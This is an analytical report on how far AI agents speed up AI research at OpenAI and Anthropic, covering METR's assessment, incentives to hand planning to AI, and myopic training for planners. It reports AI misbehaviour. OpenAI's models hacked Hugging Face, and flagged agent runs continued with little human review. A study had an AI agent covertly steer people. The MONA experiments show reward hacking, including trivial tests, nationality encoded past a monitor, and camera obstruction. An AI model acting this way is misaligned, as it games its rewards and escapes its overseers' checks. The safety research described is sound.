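With ten filters, the agents do ten times the work at ten times the speed, so a round still lasts 20 hours. The project gets shorter only if bigger batches reduce the number of rounds. If the team is looking for the best value of one setting, three rounds can replace ten, and the project takes 60 hours. If each round depends on an idea from the previous one, the project still takes 200 hours, even though the team has written ten times as much code.

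### Agent hours and human help

By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, their total running time had been lower than people's. A ratio of 3.1 does not necessarily have the same effect as quadrupling the workforce. The filter project reaches a ratio of 2.5 without necessarily finishing any sooner, and running time counts an hour spent on a failed attempt the same as an hour spent on a useful one.

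Spending has the same weakness and grows even faster. The median researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day in mid-August and, according to OpenAI's November update, $2,400 a day in October. The threshold for the heaviest tenth of users rose from more than $7,000 a day to $23,000. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that use by the typical research employee had grown 124-fold since December. OpenAI doesn't claim that research sped up by nearly that much, and warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with these figures.

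OpenAI's data on finished tasks give a better idea of the human hours that remain. In September the company reported that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. In November it estimated that agents' success rate without help on tasks of that length had risen from 13% in March to 35% in October. The first figure is a share of successful tasks, while the second is a share of all tasks. If 80 of 100 tasks succeed and 35 of those needed no help, people helped with 45 of the 80, or 56%. In the September study, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, so both successes and failures could be miscounted.

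Even one intervention can use up much of the time an agent saves. Suppose an agent takes 30 minutes to do a task that takes a person six hours, a 12-fold speedup. If it has to stop once for help from someone who is busy 90% of the time, the earlier queueing model gives an average wait of 90 minutes. The task then takes 2 hours, only a 3-fold speedup, before counting the time the person spends helping.

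Agents also shorten some of the time researchers spend waiting for other people. OpenAI's researchers used to take broken experiments to other teams' office hours. In 2026, attendance fell at several of those teams' sessions, and one team stopped holding them. Traffic also fell in one of the main internal channels for technical help, apparently without moving to another channel staffed by people. Nobody has published how many hours this saved, but the chain of dependent steps gets shorter when a researcher no longer waits until the next day for help with a crashed run.

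### Timing single tasks

The most careful way to measure how AI affects the time a task takes is to decide at random whether someone may use AI on it. METR did this in 2025 with experienced open-source developers using early-2025 models. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20%. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says its newer data suggest that more recent models speed developers up materially.

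METR now considers the method unreliable. Some developers refused to join the follow-up trial, or kept certain work out of it, because they expected AI to speed that work up and didn't want to do it unaided. This removed the tasks with the largest gains, so the true speedup was probably larger than in the raw data. Many developers also run several agents at once. If someone completes three one-hour tasks side by side in 90 minutes, each task takes 50% longer, but all three are done in half the time they would take one after another.

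The 2025 result also makes it hard to trust people's own estimates. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) gave little weight to a staff survey because of its sample size, the coarseness and framing of its questions, and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such surveys.

It is also unclear what people mean when they report being "4 times as productive". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a strict meaning, under which the company would be indifferent between having AI and having every technical employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings. The post describes a gain that large at Anthropic as very unlikely. Even with such a gain, the 200-hour project would speed up only 2.1 times, because the 140 hours of human work would shrink to 35 but the 60 hours of waiting would remain.

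### From code written to research speed

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, code contributors at the company merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code without accounting for its quality.

In July Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what the figure might mean for research. Kwa's model says that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that agents speed up only the coding, and that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research. The amount of code then rises by

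code multiple = *s* × (share of time spent coding now / share before)

where *s* is how many times faster coding has become. The new share depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution. At σ = 1 researchers keep spending half their time on code, so *s* has to be 8, and the formula from the last section gives a speedup of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Solving the two equations together for other values of σ gives:

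| σ | Coding speedup needed for 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Speedup of the researcher's work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Impossible | – | – |
| 0.3 | 115 | 3.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |

The last column barely changes. If coding is a poor substitute for other work, researchers would write eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast, which would free nearly all their coding time for other things. If it is a good substitute, a modest coding speedup is enough to produce that much code because researchers move their time into coding.

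The first row tests the strict form of Amdahl's law, in which coding and other work can't replace each other. Even with instant coding, researchers could do at most twice as much research, so they would write at most twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code contradicts this unless at least three-quarters of the new code adds nothing. Kwa thinks σ is above 0.5, because at lower values coding would have to be more than 23 times faster and take less than 17% of researchers' time. The σ of 0.61 that Tadepalli used to model AI research is just above this bound.

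All of this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold rise by a middle value of 1.83 reduces it to 4.4, and the speedup at σ = 1 falls to 2.1. Kwa's METR colleague Nate Rush suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave 2.7 times as much useful code and a speedup of 1.6.

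Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the rise. Code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times and then 8 times in the next two quarters, when AI was already writing most of the code. Kwa's central estimate is a speedup of about 2.5 times, but others at METR disagree. Line counts can't show whether people write extra code because it helps the research or because writing code with agents is easy and fun.

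Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Kwa's method with σ = 1 gives a speedup of about 1.7 for 2.8 times as much code, well above the 1.3 measured for releases. The comparison is rough, because releases aren't research and one release can contain many more changes than another. It still suggests that the method can overestimate speedups when the extra code is worth less than the old code.

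Speeding up researchers also doesn't speed up a company's research by the same factor, because research needs computing power too. Kwa uses a rule from Ryan Greenblatt in which the overall speedup equals the labour speedup to the power 0.55 multiplied by the growth in computing power to the power 0.45. With no extra computing power, a labour speedup of 2.8 gives an overall speedup of 1.8, and Rush's 1.6 gives 1.3. Doubling the overall pace would take a labour speedup of about 3.5.

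The same rule can be applied to a survey in OpenAI's November update, which asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. Under the rule, losing 30% of computing power slows research by a factor of 1.17, and losing 40% of labour slows it by a factor of 1.32. These answers imply that agents speed up research overall by a factor of about 1.2 to 1.3, much less than the spending figures might suggest. But people may find it hard to imagine losing two-fifths of their colleagues, and the rule's exponents are guesses.

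### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Measuring how fast new models improve avoids having to convert hours or lines of code into an amount of research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside attempt. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

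METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency, figures for computing power and headcount, staff surveys, and records of code and agent spending. Anthropic refused a few requests. METR didn't test the unreleased models itself.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had reported a ratio of 1.7 in its system card for Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic hadn't released.

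Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny reports that the figure was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. To explain the gap, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

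METR also considered other evidence, and most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They said that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't surprise them. Well-specified tasks have clear goals and results that can be graded, so the estimate may not apply to choosing research questions. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would exaggerate the change.

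METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If AI supplied 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one named hiring as probably the biggest factor.

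In the interviews, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Strict Amdahl's law doesn't account for this change in the mix of work. Interviewees said AI helped mainly as an assistant and couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though they saw signs that this might change soon.

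In informal Slack polls, staff using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people voted by emoji without much thought, and because a gain in one person's work isn't the same as a gain for the whole company.

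METR found no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident in this because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. The finding is consistent with the calculation, since a company that spends half of every project waiting can keep improving its models but can't go more than twice as fast without shortening the wait.

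### The redactions and the reaction to them

Readers can check little of this for themselves. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which would help most in calculating the share of the company's research that was not sped up. METR said the public had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal.

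Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, in a response that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that other companies could learn from them how to go faster. Brinsa complains that outsiders see so little of the evidence, and see it so late. Other critics found it contradictory that a company known for warning about AI was speeding up AI development.

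In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and wanted Congress to see the full report. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. Thezvi thought the report should change the minds of people who hadn't expected a large acceleration, since METR's team hadn't expected one either and Greenblatt had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Thezvi also saw no clear bottlenecks to full self-improvement within a year or so, a stronger claim than METR made.

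A second document published the same day concerned Anthropic's August risk report. According to the public version, AI was speeding up research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The difference between a speedup of 1.8 and one of 2.1 matters little for a project plan, but here it could decide whether a company's own safety rules apply.

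### Working backwards to the unaccelerated share

Amdahl's law can also run in reverse. If tasks speed up *s* times and the whole speeds up *S* times, then

unaccelerated share = 1 − (1 − 1/*S*) / (1 − 1/*s*)

With a task speedup of 12 from Anthropic's staff polls and an overall speedup of 1.9 from METR's index, AI would have sped up 52% of the old work and left 48% at its old speed. The unaccelerated share hardly depends on the doubtful poll. It would be 52% if the true task speedup were 100, and it couldn't exceed 53% even if the tasks were instant. Demirer, Musolff and Yang's figures of 2.8 for coding and 1.3 for releases give an unaccelerated share of 64%.

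The result does depend heavily on the overall speedup and on the model:

| Assumption, with tasks 12 times faster | Unaccelerated share |
| --- | --- |
| Overall speedup of 1.9, mix of work fixed (σ = 0) | 48% |
| Overall speedup of 1.3, the low end of METR's judgment | 75% |
| Overall speedup of 3, the high end | 27% |
| Overall speedup of 1.7, counting only AI's part of the rise | 55% |
| Overall speedup of 1.9, σ = 0.5 | 61% |
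| Overall speedup of 1.9, σ = 1 | 74% |

The two measurements also have different starting points. Staff compared themselves with how they would work without AI, while METR compared Anthropic with its own pace in 2024 and 2025, when some of its people were already using AI. Improving a benchmark score is also different from finishing a project sooner. Faster researchers don't directly speed up the part of a company's progress that comes from training with more computing power. If growth in computing power supplied half of Anthropic's old rate of progress and still contributes the same amount, the half that comes from research must have become 2.8 times faster to raise the total to 1.9 times the old rate. The estimated unaccelerated share of research would then be 30% instead of 48%.

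Half the work in the 200-hour project was not accelerated. This is close to the inferred 48% only by coincidence, because the project's hours are invented. The 48% also does not separate time spent waiting for experiments from work people still do. If it is all waiting, handing planning and review to an AI system would leave the speedup at 1.9. If it is all planning and review, and an AI system did that work ten times faster, the speedup would rise to about 11.

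## Whether the remaining human steps push developers to automate planning

If most of the work that AI hasn't accelerated is planning and review, a company has a reason to give that work to AI as well. As AI speeds up the rest of a project, planning and review take up a larger share of the remaining time, so automating them speeds up the project by a larger factor. Once one company does this, its competitors have to follow or fall behind. If this argument is right, decomposed research with people in charge is unstable, because the better the agents get, the more speed a company gives up by keeping people planning.

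### The growing value of the same 36 hours

In the 200-hour project, suppose a developer cuts human time from 40 hours to 4 by handing over most of the planning and review. The speedup from that one change depends on what the developer has already done:

| State of the project before the cut | Human share of the time | Hours before | Hours after | Speedup from the cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
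| Original | 20% | 200 | 164 | 1.22 |
| Coding and analysis ten times faster | 36% | 110 | 74 | 1.49 |
| Experiment chain halved as well | 50% | 80 | 44 | 1.82 |
| Coding ten times faster, but chain doubled to 120 hours | 24% | 170 | 134 | 1.27 |

The cut saves 36 hours per project in every row, which speeds up a team more when its projects are short. Over 8,000 hours of back-to-back projects, the cut would let the team finish 49 projects instead of 40 in the first row, and 182 instead of 100 in the third. In the last row, models grow and each run takes 12 hours instead of 6. Faster coding had raised the cut's speedup from 1.22 to 1.49, and the longer runs undo most of that increase.

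The same factors give a rough idea of how far a competitor falls behind by waiting. If two companies start level and one becomes 1.82 times as fast, it is nearly ten months ahead after a year. At 1.27 times as fast, it is about three months ahead.

How much a lead like that matters depends on whether it lasts. One view among AI companies is that an early advantage could compound into "a durable lead in AI itself" once models help to build their successors. If so, even a three-month lead might be decisive. But if rivals can copy the leader's methods within a few months, the lead keeps shrinking. Anthropic removed the details of its speedup from METR's report partly because rivals could learn from them, which suggests it thinks disclosing methods helps them spread.

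Two companies could both prefer to keep people in charge of planning and still both automate it, because each fears that the other will do so first. Anthropic describes the same problem with pauses in AI development, where companies are strongly tempted to quietly continue while others stop, because doing so could put them in the lead.

### Work, review and decisions

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has made this argument in the most detail. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) divides the handoff of AI research into work, review and decisions. Work includes writing code and preparing training data. Review means monitoring agents for harmful behaviour and checking the quality of their output. Decisions include setting direction (choosing questions and experiments) and authorising steps that would be costly or hard to reverse, such as a large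 training run or the release of a model.

Pistillo and colleagues claim, citing Amdahl's law, that each further step towards full handoff yields a greater speedup than the last. This can be tested on the 200-hour project by grouping its tasks into work (coding and analysis), review (checking and correcting) and decisions (choosing, decomposing and specifying). In the table, handing over review or decisions is assumed to remove all the human time they took.

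| Handed to AI | Hours before | Hours after | Speedup from this step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work, done ten times faster | 200 | 110 | 1.82 |
| Review | 110 | 92 | 1.20 |
| Decisions | 92 | 70 | 1.31 |

Handing over a given step gives a larger speedup the later it happens. Handing over decisions first would have sped up the original project only 1.12 times, compared with 1.31 times at the end. But a later handover doesn't always give a larger speedup than an earlier one. Handing over review gives a much smaller speedup than handing over coding did, because coding was the largest part of the project. The argument about incentives needs only the first, weaker claim.

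Pistillo and colleagues think companies are close to handing all the work over to AI. By November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged. Review also looks almost fully automated in their figures. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week and people read about 50 of them, which Pistillo and colleagues estimate is 0.0001% of all activity or less. But the review figures come from monitoring for misbehaviour. They don't count researchers who read an agent's result before building on it, so the percentage doesn't show how much research goes unchecked.

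Slow human review can also give developers a safety reason to hand more work to AI systems. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Pistillo and colleagues warn that delays like this may push companies to let AI systems stop jobs themselves. They also give the example of an incident that produces 5,000 flags, which would take almost two years to clear at 50 reviews a week.

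Companies have delegated decisions to AI less than any other part of research. People still set the broad direction, and senior staff and committees still make the important go/no-go decisions, which fits METR's finding that AI helped Anthropic's researchers mainly as an assistant. Pistillo and colleagues expect this to change soon, and treat a project at Anthropic and the company's automation figures as early signs.

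### What it means for Claude to lead

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does, using the 0-to-5 scale that Epoch AI designed for its list of research tasks. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means level 4, where AI does most of a task and a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5, full autonomy.

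Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records. BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

Even an exact figure of 26% wouldn't show how much planning people had handed over, because that depends on the size of the tasks. For example, Claude could lead the launch of two training runs while a person plans the project, or it could lead the task of finding out whether duplicate documents hurt a model's maths, which would make it the orchestrator for all ten rounds. Pistillo and colleagues make the related point that a company-wide average can hide a few lines of research in which AI leads every task, and they want companies to report those separately.

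The project they cite as an early sign is of the larger kind. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% matched the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% matched the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

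Two people working for a week put in perhaps 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total, so this isn't a clean measure of speed. The setting also suited AI planning unusually well, since every experiment got a score that the next one could try to beat. The high score overstated the result's usefulness, because the method didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. Anthropic says setting the direction was the only meaningful role people played. Pistillo and colleagues count choosing experiments as part of setting direction, so by their definition the agents did much of that too.

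Anthropic also tested Claude's judgment about what to do next in real research sessions. It found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour, showed models the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. It preferred the model's step 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

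But Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher's choice was poor. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If those two sets are typical, Mythos Preview would beat researchers at more than half of all decisions only if over two-thirds of the researchers' decisions were poor. A team could do better by using the model only when its researchers were about to choose poorly, but Anthropic identified those moments with hindsight.

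### Where the incentive is weaker

Anthropic argues that AI progress would keep compounding even if Claude never learned to choose good problems. People would spend most of their time setting direction, which is a few per cent of the work, and each of them would steer much more research. The 200-hour project supports this. Choosing the next question takes 10 hours, which alone would cap the speedup at 20 times, while the 60 hours of waiting cap it at 3.3 times. Until the experiments are much shorter, a developer gains more from shortening the wait than from replacing the people who choose the questions.

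Better scheduling can also remove most of the gain from handoff. In the 65-hour version of the project, where the team always has the next round ready, cutting human time to 4 hours speeds the project up by a factor of only 1.06 instead of 1.49. Pistillo and colleagues write that a research process can only run as fast as its slowest stage. That is true when stages overlap like this, but it weakens their argument, because replacing people saves very little time when the slowest stage is a training run.

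Scarce computing power has a similar effect across a whole company. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate by leading AI researchers that a company with all the world's most brilliant people but a hundredth of the computing power would probably make less progress than today's companies do. Estimates differ on how much speeding up labour helps when computing power is fixed. Anthropic had estimated that doubling its overall progress through staff productivity would take gains about ten times as large as those it was seeing. Redwood Research took this to mean labour about 40 times as fast, which it thought would far more than double progress. It guessed that a fivefold gain would be enough.

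If Anthropic's estimate was right, the company had little to gain from automating planning. METR's later figures, a twofold acceleration and staff estimates of a 12-fold gain, fit Redwood's guess better, though both are rough.

An AI planner could also lose time by choosing worse experiments. In the fastest version of the project, with 3-hour runs, a round takes 8 hours when people plan it and 4.4 hours when they hand over most of the planning and review to AI. The AI system could take 18 rounds to learn what people would learn in ten and still finish slightly sooner. That limit falls to 14 rounds with 6-hour runs and 12 with 12-hour runs, so the longer the runs, the closer an AI planner's judgment has to be to a person's to save time. Extra rounds also use more computing power, which this comparison doesn't include.

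Long experiments also make slow human thinking more worthwhile. Suppose people spent two hours instead of one choosing each question, and this cut the number of rounds from ten to eight. With 3-hour runs, the extra thought would save 8 of the project's 80 hours. With 12-hour runs, it would save 26 of 170 hours.

Go/no-go decisions are the extreme case. Suppose someone takes 4 hours to decide whether to start a training run that lasts three months, or about 2,190 hours. An instant decision would save 0.2% of the time, while taking the 4 hours saves time on average if it reduces the chance of a wasted run by at least 0.2 percentage points. Even a company that cares only about speed has almost no reason to automate this decision.

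Small approvals are different because they come up so often. Mint reports that an automated monitor at Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by research and engineering agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000. Approving them by hand, at one second each, would have kept about 1,700 people busy all month. Whether companies hand off a decision therefore depends heavily on how often it comes up. They have already automated the most frequent approvals, and handling the rare, expensive ones by hand takes them little time.

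Mistakes in direction are also harder to notice than mistakes in a single subtask. Pistillo and colleagues worry that an AI planner with hidden goals might steer research towards models that are harder to monitor, or approve safety experiments that waste resources. An honest planner with poor judgment could do similar damage to a company's results. This gives a company a commercial reason to keep people in charge of direction, but doing so helps only if those people exercise judgment. Otherwise, AI could do much of the planning even with a person in every planning role. In 86% of cases in a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favour.

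### Pauses, and what the evidence shows so far

Companies also gave up some speed for safety in 2026. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a startup that hosts AI models and data. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI stopped one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks. Competitive pressure therefore doesn't settle every decision. But two weeks is a short delay compared with that from keeping people in charge of planning. A company that gave up a speedup of 1.49 to do so would be about six months behind after a year. OpenAI was also reacting to a specific incident, whereas the risk from handing over planning may never produce one that forces a company to stop.

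That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for government regulation and an industry-wide slowdown while his own company was speeding up. OpenAI's Sam Altman also wanted a slower pace but thought companies would manage it themselves. President Trump rejected new rules.

Anthropic's position on pausing helps explain the mismatch. The company expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but says a pause by one company would mostly change which company was ahead. By the same reasoning, a single company that kept people in charge of planning would be slowed by the full amount but get little of the safety benefit.

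None of this shows that the incentive has changed what developers do yet. The closest case is code review. Anthropic reports that human review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more code, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it enters the codebase. This matches the argument's prediction, but Anthropic had another reason to add the reviewer. A test on past changes found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's chat website, all of which its engineers had missed. Anthropic also doesn't say that the automated reviewer replaced human ones.

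The share of work led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26%, and this also has two possible explanations. Companies may have handed over more work because people were slowing them down, or because the models had become good enough to take on larger tasks. Toner and colleagues note that some observers see AI's role in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. On that view, people would adopt better tools even without a race. Policy could also hold the share down. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic is considering a rule that people must approve certain decisions, though it hasn't said which.

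Two proposed measurements would show more directly who is planning. A company could report how much computing power its agents may use on experiments without human approval, and how often people reject bad proposals that testers have planted among the agents' suggestions. A rising computing limit would show that people were giving up control over experiments, and a falling rejection rate would show that their approval had become a weaker check.

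A breakdown by team might show why developers hand planning to AI. If they do it to avoid waiting for people, teams with short experiments should hand it over first, because human time is the largest share of their projects. If they do it because models have become good enough at planning, teams whose results are easy to score should go first, even if each experiment takes days. Many projects have both short experiments and easily scored results, so only projects with one but not the other would help tell the two explanations apart. Anthropic has published only company-wide shares, which can't distinguish them.

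## Whether an automated planner needs long-horizon training

A company that hands planning to an AI system doesn't have to train the system on long projects. How long a system runs is separate from how far back its training passes rewards. A planner could work on the duplicates project for a week even if every reward in its training covered a single decision. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, point to language models as a small-scale example, since the models write coherent paragraphs even though their basic training rewards them for predicting one piece of text at a time.

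People fear that long-horizon training could give an automated planner hidden aims. If a planner trained on single decisions can run a research project well enough, a company can automate planning without taking that risk.

### Four orchestrators for the same ten rounds

Suppose agents have already made the coding and analysis in the duplicates project ten times faster, which leaves 10 hours of that work and 60 hours of waiting. Suppose also that agents and tests write the instructions and check the results, so the orchestrator only has to choose the next experiment. Four kinds of orchestrator could make that choice.

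A person with these tools reads each comparison and spends an hour deciding what to test next, while a fixed program changes the filter, runs the test and keeps whichever version scores best. Real systems of this kind pair the program with a language model that suggests the changes. Andrej Karpathy's Autoresearch, for instance, repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model and scores each edit on a fixed measure.

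The other two orchestrators are language models. The step-trained planner starts afresh each round. It reads a written plan and the latest results, proposes the next experiments and updates the plan. During its training, an approver scored each proposal before anyone ran it. The outcome-trained planner works through all ten rounds without restarting. Its training rewarded the final maths score and reinforced every choice that led up to it.

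| Orchestrator | What it is rewarded for | Dependencies it can handle | Human hours | Total hours | Typical failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person with tools | Nothing directly, but learns from past projects | Any, including results that change the question | 10 | 80 | Runs out of attention |
| Fixed program | Nothing, because it simply keeps the best score | The next test starts from the best version so far | 4 | 74 | Improves the score without improving the model |
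| Step-trained planner | Approval of each proposal | Any that the written plan records | 5 | 75 | Proposes plans that only look good |
| Outcome-trained planner | The result of the whole project | Any, including ones nobody wrote down | 2 | 72 | Learns to cheat across several rounds |

The hours are invented. For the fixed program, they cover writing the scoring rule and reading the final result. The person overseeing the step-trained planner spends an hour on the opening question, 12 minutes reading each round's plan, and an hour on each of two reviews of the project's direction. The person overseeing the outcome-trained planner only chooses the project and judges the result.

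The outcome-trained planner saves 3 hours of human time compared with the step-trained one, but each extra round adds 7 hours of coding and waiting. The case for long-horizon training therefore has to rest on better choices that reduce the number of rounds. Outcome training would shorten the project from 75 hours to 58 if it cut the number of rounds to eight, but would make it only 4% faster if the number stayed the same. The human time saved matters more when experiments are short. With 5 hours of waiting instead of 60, the project would take 20 hours with the step-trained planner and 17 with the outcome-trained one.

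The fixed program is the easiest to set up, but when scores are noisy, the top score among many tries is partly luck. If ten filters are equally good and chance moves each score by about half a point, the top one will look about 0.8 points better than average. The program also has no way to detect when a score has stopped measuring what people care about. Anthropic's agents working on weak supervision, for example, had a fixed score to aim for. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the agents ran all their experiments on small open models, and when Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was a statistically insignificant 0.5 points.

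### Training on approval of single steps

In ordinary reinforcement learning, training strengthens a choice according to all the rewards that follow it. For a choice in the first of ten rounds, leaving out any discount for later rewards, that is

value of the choice = *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*₁₀

where *r*₁ is the reward in round 1, and so on. Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, replace this with

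value of the choice = *r*₁ + *a*₁

where *a*₁ is an approver's estimate of how much the choice will help later. They call the method myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The approver looks ahead, but the training doesn't.

Suppose the planner has to choose a baseline in round 1, the raw-text model that it will compare every filter against. It could train that model with poor settings so that every later filter looks like a bigger improvement. An approver scores the proper baseline 0.8 and the poor one 0.5, because the poor one is less informative. But the poor baseline adds 0.1 to the reward in each of the nine later rounds. Under ordinary training its total is 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, so the cheat is reinforced. The single-step method compares only 0.5 with 0.8, so it favors the proper baseline even if the approver doesn't suspect a trick.

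Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings. In each, they gave both kinds of training the same rewards and changed only how far back the rewards were passed.

In the first, a version of Google's Gemini model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how thorough they were. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a high reward but did badly on separate, better tests. With single-step training, it earned less reward but wrote better code.

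In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalised any mention of it, and then accepted or rejected the loan from the rewritten text alone. In the constructed data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The model with ordinary training hid the nationality in its tone, for example by describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor rarely detected this. The model with single-step training scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

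The third was a simple grid game in which an agent is meant to push one block into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees the block go in. An agent trained over many steps learned to obstruct the camera with one block so it could score twice. The single-step agent pushed one block in and finished.

These results show that approving each step isn't enough if training still adds up the rewards. But the language-model tests had only two steps each, the longer test was a toy problem, and none of the tests involved research.

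The approver also can't use the results. When the researchers scored loan summaries by how well a frozen copy of the model finished the task with them, the hidden nationality reappeared in the summaries. This matters for training planners because the obvious way to score plans is by how they turned out. Anthropic's test of Claude's next steps in research sessions, for instance, used a judge that could see how each session ended. That is a reasonable way to measure judgment, but using the judge's verdicts as training rewards would make the rewards depend on outcomes again.

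Agents trained on approval won't learn strategies that nobody understands, whether harmful or excellent. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder and recognized as brilliant only after the game. An approver would have rated it poorly. Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for today's systems, whose potential for harm they consider limited. They developed it for systems far more capable than people.

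One compromise is to pass rewards back over a few steps. In the grid game, when the approver's estimates were poor, single-step training often failed to solve the task. A somewhat longer horizon fixed this without any cheating, but much longer horizons brought the cheating back. A research planner could learn from the results of two or three rounds, although nobody knows in advance how many rounds would be safe.

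### An orchestrator trained on whole tasks

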